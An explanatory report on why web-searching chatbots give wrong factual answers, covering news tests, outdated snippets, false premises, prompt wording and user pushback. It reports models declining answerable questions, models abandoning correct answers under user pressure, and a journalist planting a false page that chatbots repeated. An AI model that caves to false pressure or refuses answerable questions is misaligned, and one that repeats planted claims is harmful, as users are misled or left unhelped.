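When chatbots that search the web get a fact wrong, it is usually because they didn't find the right page. They either find nothing relevant or find a page on the same subject that gives a different figure. They can also rely on out-of-date search results, accept a false assumption in the question, or repeat a false claim someone put online.

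### How accurate are chatbots on the day's news?

News is a good test of search because no model can have learned about the latest events in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026 on stories that were mostly less than a day old. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the top stories of each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), for a total of 2,100. One question was what had cut short the first fueling rehearsal for NASA's Artemis II mission. The correct answer was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong options included an interrupted flow of helium.

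All six systems answered the questions on the same day, using their own companies' search tools.

| System | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

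Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake on about 1 in 22 questions, and GPT-5 on about 1 in 7. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, but the researchers' checks suggest the advantage was no more than about one point.

These scores are higher than users should expect, because users don't give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70% and 71% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The systems ranked in the same order, but the weakest lost the most. GPT-4o mini dropped by about 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro by about 11.

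Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If a system could answer 71% of the questions and picked at random among five options for the rest, it would score about 77% (71 + 29/5). The options must have helped in other ways, probably by letting systems rule out some answers or match an option to a number on a page they had found.

To measure how much the systems depended on search, Suzgun and colleagues switched it off for the English questions. The leading systems got 51–61% right without search, compared with 89–97% with it. GPT-5 lost the least, 31 percentage points, and Grok 4 lost the most, 46. The systems still got more than half of the questions right because many were about familiar people and long-running stories, and because a random guess had a 20% chance of being right. In Hindi, GPT-5 lost only 15 points without search, mainly because search had helped it less in that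 language.

### Finding nothing, or finding a different source

The six systems gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three language models classified each wrong answer by cause, and the researchers used the cause that the majority chose.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant content, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a different source with different details | 32.7% |
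| Had the right information but gave the answer in the wrong form | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source accounts for very few. These shares are approximate because all three language models agreed on only 54.5% of the cases. The third cause comes mostly from the test format. In one case, GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but chose the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs.

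Systems most often failed to find anything relevant when a question was about a local event or a person few outlets had covered. They could still produce a plausible answer. One question asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting in Canada. Gemini 3 Pro found that the lockdown began at 13:20 and lasted more than two hours, so it chose 15:30. The BBC had reported that he waited until after 17:00.

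The second cause is a mismatch between sources. For example, the researchers asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant sailors are Indian. The answer key used the 7% figure from a BBC Hindi article, but English-language shipping reports give 10–12%. GPT-5 found the 10% figure on a shipping news site and chose that option, which accurately reflected its source but didn't match the answer key.

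GPT-5 may not have been wrong about the sailors, because the question didn't mention the BBC and the study did not establish that 7% was the better estimate. A similar problem arose with an English question about the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. The BBC said about six million, but Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and chose five million, which the test marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues accept that such answers may be defensible. Haas and colleagues removed questions with conflicting sources from SimpleQA Verified for this reason, and a similar check here would probably have raised the scores.

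Other mismatches led to clear mistakes. The BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than 5 million Canadian dollars (3.6 million US dollars) per episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 3.6 million figure in another publication and apparently took it for Canadian dollars. When asked how many people had left a flooded Moroccan city, GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, while the BBC reported about 180,000. Since 50,000 was not an option, GPT-5 chose 10,000.

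Every system did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%, while the averages for the other five languages were between 88.9% and 91.3%. The systems could read and write Hindi well, so the researchers mainly blame search tools that cover Hindi pages poorly and return English ones instead. For Hindi questions, the systems cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. But English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations, so this is weak evidence that English sources caused the gap. BBC Hindi also published more local stories, and questions about those were harder in every language. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, so a user in India might get better results.

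Legal restrictions may also have affected the ranking. The BBC limits AI companies' access to its site and has threatened to sue over unauthorized use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited it. A product that complies with the restrictions has to find the same detail elsewhere, which makes a mismatch with the expected answer more likely. Part of Grok 4's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from access to the pages the questions were based on.

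### Outdated answers from search snippets

When a fact changes, pages with the old version usually stay online. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, which includes the example of the chatbot that named PayPal's former CEO, Walters and colleagues studied how this affects chatbots' answers. All 225 facts in the study had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. The researchers recorded both the old and new versions so they could tell outdated answers from other errors.

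In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna and six setups of open models received a fixed list of ten search results for each question, including one that linked to a page with the current answer. But the models often answered from the snippets without opening any of the pages.

With the fixed results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The difference was much larger for sports questions, most of which asked which club a player belonged to. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-based answers to sports questions were outdated (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% of answers that cited an opened page (1 of 48).

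The snippets help explain why sports questions were so difficult. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the player's current club, and for 70%, at least one named the old club. A model that read only the snippets would therefore often see both clubs and have to choose between them. For changes to the official labels of medicines, the snippets contained the new text in only 8% of cases and never contained the old text, so a model usually had to open the page to find the answer.

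One outdated answer out of 48 is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The comparison also mixes models of different ability. The small model Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76% of its searches, but it might have made more mistakes than the others even if it had opened as many pages.

A separate experiment is better evidence that reading the page helps. The researchers told three open models that an athlete plays for a club the athlete had left, and asked whether this was accurate. The table shows how often each model wrongly said yes.

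| Model | Had to search for the page | Page included in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

All 14 of Gemma's mistakes came when it had not opened a page. Qwen accepted the old club in 8 cases even after reading the right page, so reading it doesn't always prevent an outdated answer.

To investigate these remaining failures, Walters and colleagues measured how strongly the models favored each club at successive layers, the stages of calculation that lead to the next word. The prompts stated the old club as fact but also included the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen failed, it often favored the new club for part of the calculation, then favored the old one in the final layers. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change the answer. The researchers did not alter the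 calculation to test what caused this.

Users can catch many outdated answers by opening the cited page. When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 citations for current answers.

### Questions with a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news, so Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots with questions about real stories, changing one detail in each, such as who had said something. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had died. The right choice was "None of the above", but GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson". It also wrote that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and did not correct the claim that he was dead.

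The researchers put 100 such questions to each of four systems and recorded whether the system chose the right option and whether it pointed out or corrected the false premise. The systems answered 88–96% of the ordinary English questions correctly over the same four days. The table shows the results for questions with false premises, using figures from the paper and from *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary by two of the researchers.

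| System | Chose the right option | Detected the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 78 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so it chose the wrong option on at least 32 questions where it had detected the false premise. Grok 4 chose the right option without detecting the false premise on at least 11 questions.

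Detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are separate skills. To detect a false premise, a system has to check the question's assumptions as well as search for an answer. It then has to find out what really happened or recognize that none of the options fits. A system that searches well can sometimes find the right facts without detecting that they conflict with the question. The researchers think this explains Grok 4's results.

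In an ordinary conversation, noticing a mistake in the question may matter more than choosing the right answer. A user who reads that Jesse Jackson Jr. is alive learns something important, even if the chatbot then gets the name wrong. A correct answer that doesn't mention the mistake leaves the user with a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be more useful on such questions than its 46% score suggests, if it tells the user about the mistake.

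These percentages don't show how often chatbots fail when real users make mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions to mislead, all of them were in English, and newer models have since replaced the four systems. The researchers describe the results as suggestive.

### False claims placed online

A chatbot can also find a relevant page and report it accurately, but still give a wrong answer because the page is false. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described how easily he made this happen. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

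Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating Germain's claim. According to Futurism, Claude did not. Some chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke, so he added a statement that it was not satire. After that, they seemed to treat the page as serious.

The trick probably worked because almost nobody else had written about the subject. A search for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists would lead to Germain's page, and no other page would contradict it, whereas a false claim about the capital of France would have to compete with millions of correct pages. The model may be misled without opening the false page, since Walters and colleagues warn that misleading text in a snippet can be enough. A marketing consultant told the BBC that a company could use the same method to put its product at the top of a list of the best waterproof shoes.

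NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Between the two tests, companies gave the chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes improved some answers but also led chatbots to spread more falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That test used only ten claims, so the drop from 35% is weak evidence of improvement.

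A more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had better results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

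The other quarter includes answers that were partly right. In one, Meta AI attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. *Le Point* had never reported this. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, but NPR did not count this as a correction because the answer had to challenge the story from the beginning.

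NPR also checked ordinary search results, and counted a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots left the stories completely unchallenged less often than search engines did. For this kind of question, asking a chatbot seems no worse than reading a page of links, and may be better.

The chatbots handled some false premises in this test very well. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. They probably did better here than on the altered BBC questions partly because journalists and fact-checkers often write about prominent propaganda, while nobody publishes a correction of a small mistake found only in one user's question. The chatbots in the July test may also have used newer models.

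None of these figures measures how often chatbots make errors in everyday use, because the testers deliberately chose false stories that were spreading. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

### What a better model could fix

Walters and colleagues made sure the right page was always among the ten results, so poor search results can't explain the remaining errors. When the models gave an answer to an open question, it was still wrong 5–14% of the time. A better model could avoid many of these errors by opening more pages and giving more weight to what it reads. Better software around the model can also help. When the researchers repeated the instructions after each page the model opened, this corrected 41 of 157 failures on a task that required finding one outdated statement in a list.

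False premises are also largely a problem for the model. Gemini 3 Pro missed 20% of them and GPT-5 missed 64%, so even models of the same generation had plenty of room to improve.

When a chatbot finds nothing relevant, the cause may be the model, which writes the query and chooses which results to use. In Google's FACTS test, models that used the same search engine had very different scores. But no query can find a page that the search engine has not indexed. Closing the gap in Hindi probably requires better coverage of Hindi pages, and access to the BBC's articles may require an agreement with the BBC.

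Preventing errors from mismatched sources requires improving both the search and the model. The most useful answer to the question about sailors would have given both figures and the source of each. A better model could give that answer, but only if the search returned the Hindi article as well as the English reports.

False claims are hardest for chatbots to handle when nobody has corrected them yet. A better model could point out that a claim comes from a single personal website, or decline to repeat it, but it may have no reliable source for the correct answer. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact tested whether publishing a correction helps. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing fact checks of them, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months, but this count doesn't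 measure how often the chatbots were wrong.

A reliable source helps a chatbot only if the model finds it and uses it correctly. Once the fact check was online, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

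OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for developers, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently rejected the false claims when the company tried them. However, Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already available, so the test doesn't show how Gemini would have answered when the claims were new.

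## How much does the wording of the prompt change the answer?

In August 2026, Epoch AI added three sentences to every question in its SimpleQA Verified test, telling the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test", that a wrong answer carries no penalty, and that it should give its single best guess. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average before the change and declined almost none after it.

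The models differed widely around that average. When asked the bare question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, even more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of the time. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18%, even if it had stored every answer.

Epoch AI developed the wording with Generality Labs, a partner organization. They tested 12 models on each of the 1,000 questions with nine candidate instructions and with no instruction, which produced at least 120,000 answers.

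The new scores are better for comparing how much models can recall, because they depend far less on how cautious each model is. Cautious models should gain the most. If one in eleven of the extra guesses were right, roughly what Kalai and colleagues found for GPT-5 Mini, Haiku would gain about 7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.2. But the new scores are a worse guide to ordinary use, because Haiku usually gives no answer to the bare question, while Gemini nearly always gives one, right or wrong.

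The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model attempts an answer, whether it recalls the fact, and what form its answer takes. Accuracy depends on all three, so a higher score after a change of wording doesn't necessarily mean that the model recalled more. Epoch AI's instruction mainly affects whether the model attempts an answer. The request for a single guess also affects form, since it discourages replies that list several candidates. In products with search, words like "recent" also seem to make some models more likely to look something up.

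### Prompts that make a model decline

Offering a model "Unknown" as an answer option can make it decline questions that it has some idea how to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

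The figures suggest that the models knew the answers to about a third of these questions and had good reason to decline the others. If a model knew the answer to a share x of the questions and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be x + (1 − x)/2, which equals 66% when x is 32%. This is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the models could have answered and were biased toward declining.

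The models' explanations for declining to answer were not much help. When the researchers asked whether the problem was the model's ability or the question, the response in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question had no answer.

The same instruction can also affect models very differently. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer multiple-choice questions only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. A prompt they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80% and only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma decline every question when the threshold was 100%.

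Choosing a separate prompt for each model is reasonable in a study of how models use confidence, but it would be unfair in a ranking, because a tester could improve any model's score by trying more prompts on it. Epoch AI avoids this by giving every model the same instruction.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested giving a model a role, such as a tax analyst or a world-class programmer. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested whether this makes answers more accurate. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts described the model as an expert in a field such as physics or law. Others described it as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

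Telling a model that it was an expert did not reliably improve any model's accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions. The only statistically significant gain, about 10 percentage points, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. The researchers treat this as a quirk of that model. With dozens of comparisons, we would also expect a few to look significant by chance.

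On 300 further questions about engineering, law and chemistry, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained about 9 points when it played an engineering expert. Matching the expert's field to the question didn't generally help. Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, and all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions.

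A mismatched persona could make a model refuse to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 times in 25 when the prompt described it as an expert in an unrelated field, usually citing a lack of expertise. The lower accuracy in those cases came partly from these refusals rather than from failures of recall.

The study used multiple-choice questions that often require reasoning, so it doesn't directly measure how a persona affects recall of a date or a name. In one of the two sets, people with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% right. But if calling a model a physicist doesn't help it answer physics questions, there is little reason to expect calling it a historian to help it recall when a treaty took effect.

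### Asking the same thing in other words

Rewording a question usually has little effect on a model's average accuracy, but it can change which questions the model gets right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy typically changed only modestly, but for some models the result differed between wordings on more than 23% of the questions.

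Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers without changing the overall score, because the gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with each of two wordings. If it gets 58 questions right with both, then another 12 are right only with the first wording and 12 only with the second. The score is 70 either way, but the result differs on 24 questions.

This experiment comes closest to measuring recall. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly, and suggest that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it inconsistently. That fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models fail to recall many facts they have stored. Still, one correct answer across several paraphrases is a generous standard, because a model that guesses gets another chance with each wording. A model's answers can also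 vary when the wording stays the same.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), an earlier study, reports similar results with multiple-choice questions. On average, models chose the same answer for every paraphrase on about 70–85% of the questions, and gave two to four different answers on the rest. Only a minority of models were consistent on nearly every question. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model that always chooses the same wrong option counts as perfectly consistent.

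If two wordings of a question mean the same thing but get different answers, at least one of the answers is wrong. "When did the album go gold?" and "When did the album come out?" do not mean the same thing. Adding a false premise also changes the question, and can mislead a model that would have answered the original correctly.

### Repeating the question

Repeating a prompt word for word can help a model answer correctly if it doesn't reason before answering. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can use only earlier words as context for each word. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without the question as context. When the whole prompt appears twice, the model can use the question from the first copy when it processes the options in the second.

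*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested in early 2025 whether seven models answer more accurately when the prompt is repeated. With reasoning off, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words rather than the length.

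The largest gains came on tasks that the researchers designed to show the effect. One task is to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21% to 97%. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find it. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 22, probably because models often restate the question when they reason.

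Repeating a short factual question can prevent far fewer mistakes, because there is no list to search and there are no options to misread. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports a more relevant test, in which only the question was repeated. It used three question sets, including Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. Repetition did not affect accuracy. Repeating a one-line question to a current reasoning model is probably not worth the effort.

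### Adding worked examples

Another common technique is to put a few sample questions and good answers before the real question. The clearest effect should be on the answer's form, since the examples show the model how long and direct an answer should be.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) at the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested this in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. Their question set, CitizenQuery-UK, has about 22,000 questions on public services such as benefits and taxes. They gave these to 11 models, with no examples in the prompt and with three. Another model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against an expected answer based on the government's website. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with the share of expected facts that the model's answer covers.

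The Open Data Institute's full results are more mixed than its summary, which says that models given examples said less and became less accurate. With examples, the average score fell for six models and rose for five, and the mean change across all 11 was a drop of only about 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fall, from 0.84 to 0.80, and Kimi K2 had the largest rise, from 0.75 to 0.80.

Scores tended to rise and fall with the length of the answers. Six models made fewer claims when given examples, and five of those six scored lower. The other five made more claims, and four scored higher. This partly supports the institute's concern about concise answers, but it may also reflect the scoring method. A shorter answer can leave out an expected fact without saying anything false, and a true statement counts as unsupported if it isn't in the expected answer.

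The experiment therefore doesn't separate the form of an answer from its accuracy. Its expected answers averaged about 500 characters, whereas a one-word answer leaves little to omit. Examples in the prompt might still help with short answers by stopping a model from adding details that a strict grader would mark wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Asking in another language

The language of a question can affect the answer more than its wording does. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference. According to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026), the report's researchers tested five models in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, gives the average results.

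| Language | Average accuracy | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7% |

The models made almost twice as many errors in Swahili as in English. Results in Spanish, French and Portuguese were close to those in English. The models did worse in languages with less text online, which suggests that they recalled facts less reliably in languages that were rarer in their training data. Poor translations of the questions could produce a similar pattern, and a model that is weaker in a language could also misinterpret a question that it would answer correctly in English.

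A bilingual user may do better to ask in English about a widely known fact, but not always about a local one. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, chatbots often missed details from BBC Hindi because their searches returned English pages.

### What happens when the user disagrees

All the experiments so far changed what the model saw before its first answer. Once a user objects to that answer, the prompt also includes the model's reply, the objection and often another possible answer. A tester who counts the later reply is measuring how the model responds to disagreement as well as what it can recall. The result also depends on which answers people challenge. If users object only to answers they know are wrong, a model that always changes its answer when challenged will look good at correcting itself.

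The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested the opposite case, in which the user is wrong. The best models had answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this sustained pressure, as Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.

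Of the answers that changed, about 80% did so at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues. If these changes account for the whole fall in accuracy, the first objection lowered it by about 25 to 28 points, while claims of expertise and false evidence lowered it by only another 6 or 7.

Heath writes that every model eventually gave up correct answers and confirmed false statements. No model resisted every time, but correct answers fell by about a third, so most of them remained. Some models even agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Their training must have included an enormous amount of correct text on that subject, so familiarity with a fact is evidently not enough to prevent a model from contradicting it.

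### Does the model still know the answer after giving in?

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked eight small open models short factual questions, each in two different wordings, and continued only if both answers were right. The user in the experiment then proposed a plausible wrong answer in up to four steps: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. As soon as the model accepted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, both in that conversation and in a fresh one.

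The table shows five of the models. The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model had given in.

| Model | Accepted the wrong answer | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
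| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Llama and the 7B DeepSeek model switched from the right answer to a wrong one about equally often after reading the argument. When the researchers asked again, DeepSeek returned to the right answer every time, but Llama almost never did. Llama still answered 89% of the same questions correctly in a fresh conversation, so the argument made a correct answer less likely only while it was part of the input.

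The two final questions in this test were worded differently, which could explain some of the gap, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's failures, using the same final question each time. Llama answered correctly in 16 cases when the whole argument stayed in the conversation, and in 42 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment came before the final question. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the differences were too uncertain to show that removing the argument helped.

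The wording of the objection mattered too. Qwen 3.5 4B accepted wrong answers 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure came one step at a time than when it came all at once at the end. With ordinary disagreement instead of the full sequence, Qwen gave in only three times, compared with 47 for Llama.

These small models are a poor guide to how often a leading chatbot accepts a wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models may also do so, but within the Qwen family, larger models did so clearly less often. On the 78 questions that all three sizes had passed, the 9B model's rate of accepting the wrong answer was 45 percentage points lower than the 2B model's. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models through hosting services and saved 87 cases in which a model accepted the wrong answer. When they asked again in the same conversation, the model answered correctly in 79 of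 those cases.

Pressure from a user can make a model decline to answer instead of agreeing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models by giving them evidence along with hints about what the answer might be. When the evidence was neutral and a user insisted on a claim, the rate of declining to answer was 41.3 percentage points higher than with no hint for gpt-oss and 21.1 points higher for Qwen3.5. A confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's rate by 31.9 points.

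In that experiment, the insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim, and a model that can't confirm something may reasonably reply that it can't. The researchers note that they changed the speaker and the wording together, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from pressure. As with Epoch AI's instruction, the model's willingness to answer changed, and nothing suggests a loss of knowledge.

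### When does a second look help?

Asking a chatbot to reconsider can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the model's first-attempt accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that it fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

f × (1 − a) − b × a.

If a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, it has nine right answers for every wrong one. Revising them raises accuracy only if the model is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If its first answers are right 40% of the time, correcting a wrong answer needs to be only about two-thirds as likely as making a right one wrong.

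If the first objection makes a model with 90% accuracy abandon a quarter of its right answers, roughly the rate that the UNESCO and UCL figures imply, its accuracy would fall by 22.5 percentage points. Correcting every wrong answer would gain only 10, so objecting to every answer would make the model less accurate on easy questions. A neutral request to check the answer may do less damage than a false correction, but neither experiment measured that.

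Rechecking an answer is more likely to help when it adds reliable information. Supplying the exact rule greatly raised accuracy in Epstein's medical test, so a user who has a trustworthy page can paste in the relevant passage. But the model may not be able to tell a trustworthy passage from a false one. The UNESCO and UCL researchers used fabricated evidence, among other methods, to get models to abandon correct answers.

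Without such a page, it is better to ask again in a new conversation and leave out both the earlier answer and the suspected correction. The user could ask "In what year did the treaty take effect?" rather than "Wasn't it 1994?", which suggests an answer the model could agree with. If the two answers differ, the user knows to look the fact up. This works in much the same way as Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, and neither can catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

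## How often does the same question get a different answer when it is asked again?

On hard factual questions, a leading model may give two different answers about a third of the time. This is a rough estimate from Kalai and colleagues, who tried a safeguard that had a model answer each question twice and decline if the answers differed. With the safeguard, GPT-5 answered about 56% of the questions instead of 93%, so its two answers differed on roughly 37% of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was about 29%. Answers varied much less in other tests. When Epstein repeated questions from the Australian medical test, 276 of 284 results agreed.

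### Why the answer changes

Two runs of the same question can differ for several reasons, and setting the temperature to zero removes only one of them.

| Cause | What changes between runs | Does temperature zero remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The tokens that the software picks | Yes |
| Batching on the server | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | No |
| Web search | The pages that the model reads | No |
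| Routing | The model that answers | No |
| Saved memory or earlier conversation | Extra text in the model's input | No |

Sampling affects small models most. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice general-knowledge questions ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Nine small models were consistent on an average of 69% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. These averages are approximate, partly because the paper lists identical results for two models of very different sizes, which looks like a copying mistake.

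When a chatbot searches the web, it may write a different query each time, and the search engine may return different pages for the same query. Stanford HAI reports that chatbots in the news test almost always answered correctly once they had found the right source, so a change in the search results can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A new page can also change the answer quickly. For example, some chatbots switched to the right answer after Full Fact published its fact checks.

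A chatbot can route the same question to a strong model in the morning and a weaker one in the evening, for example because the user has reached a limit. Over several weeks, a model update can also change which model answers.

A new conversation may not start fresh, because some chatbots save details about a user or draw on earlier chats and add them to the input. If someone argued last week that a treaty took effect in 1994, that date could be part of the input when they ask again today. Two people who type the same question may also get different answers for this reason.

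### Why temperature zero is not enough

Repeating a question often produces a different answer even at temperature zero, a setting that should produce the same answer each time. The company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds the sum to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

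Thinking Machines Lab argued that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the size of the batch changes, the software may divide up the sums differently, which changes the rounding. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people had assumed that answers varied because chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab argued that this is not the main cause, because the calculation that produces each token usually contains no step where the finishing order matters.

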